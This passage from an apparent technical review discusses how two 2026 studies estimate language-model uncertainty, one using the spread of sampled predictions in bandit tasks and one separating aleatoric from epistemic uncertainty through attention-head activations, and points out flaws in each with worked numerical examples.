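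In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) test bandits that combine numbers with text by asking Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 several times to predict each arm's reward. They add the standard deviation of each arm's predictions to the average and choose the arm with the highest total. They acknowledge that this standard deviation mixes epistemic uncertainty with the randomness of sampling. For instance, raising the sampling temperature tends to widen the spread even though the model has no less information about the arms.

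The spread also depends on how the model interprets the question. If it always answers with the expected reward, its answers may be identical even when it is very uncertain about the arm. If it simulates possible rewards, its answers will vary even when it has no uncertainty about the arm's reward distribution.

The method can still work well. A version that asked about all the arms in a single prompt had an average regret of 2.6 on a task whose rewards depended on text, compared with 10.2 for a standard linear method. The linear method was better when rewards were a simple function of numbers. Overall, Berdica and colleagues found that bandit methods that need little computation could match or beat the language models when the bandit methods received the text as numerical vectors. A language model's general knowledge about the text may have helped it choose, so low regret in some tasks doesn't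 show that the spread measured ignorance.

Stated confidence has a similar limitation. A model's statement that it is 70% sure the next flip will be heads is a marginal prediction in words, and it doesn't show how the prediction would change after a tail. A model could also state a range for the coin's chance of heads, which would at least be a claim about the environment. But the range might not match how the model's predictions change as flips arrive, and like the output of an evidential network, it would cover only one coin at a time.

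### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty inside a prompt

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty using the model's internal activations. They first find the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that matter most for using the prompt's examples. For each prompt, they sum these heads' activations and insert the result into a later stage of the model's computation. They treat the changed prediction as what the model would predict if it knew the task. They use the entropy of this prediction to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and subtract it from the original prediction's entropy to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

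This would match the usual decomposition if the inserted activations were random draws from the model's posterior over tasks and the method averaged over many of them. But Chung and colleagues use only one insertion, because averaging over more made little difference. With a single draw, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be negative. Suppose a model gives one of two labels a probability of 90% before the insertion and 50% after it. The entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, and subtracting the new entropy from the original gives an epistemic uncertainty of −0.368 nats.

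They test the method by changing the prompts, with each change meant to affect only one kind of uncertainty. Flipping some of the example labels, or using questions with two correct answers, should raise aleatoric uncertainty. Rewording the final question and adding odd characters should raise epistemic uncertainty. They then check whether each estimate rises with the size of the change, and report that their method is more reliable than existing ones.

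Such a test checks whether the estimates change in the right direction, but not whether they have the right size. Also, when there are few examples, flipping labels changes both kinds of uncertainty rather than only the intended one, even for an ideal predictor. Suppose the labels follow one of two opposite rules, and the prompt contains a single example. If no labels are flipped, the example settles which rule is right, and epistemic uncertainty about the next label is zero. For an ideal predictor given the flip rate, that uncertainty is 0.15 nats when 10% of labels are flipped at random and 0.07 nats when 30% are. With many examples, the rule becomes clear and the problem mostly disappears.

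A more direct test is to add the final question and one of its labels to the prompt, then ask the same question again. The prediction should change if the model's uncertainty came from ignorance. The second question needs a fresh label, because reusing the first would favour a model that simply repeats the last label in its prompt.
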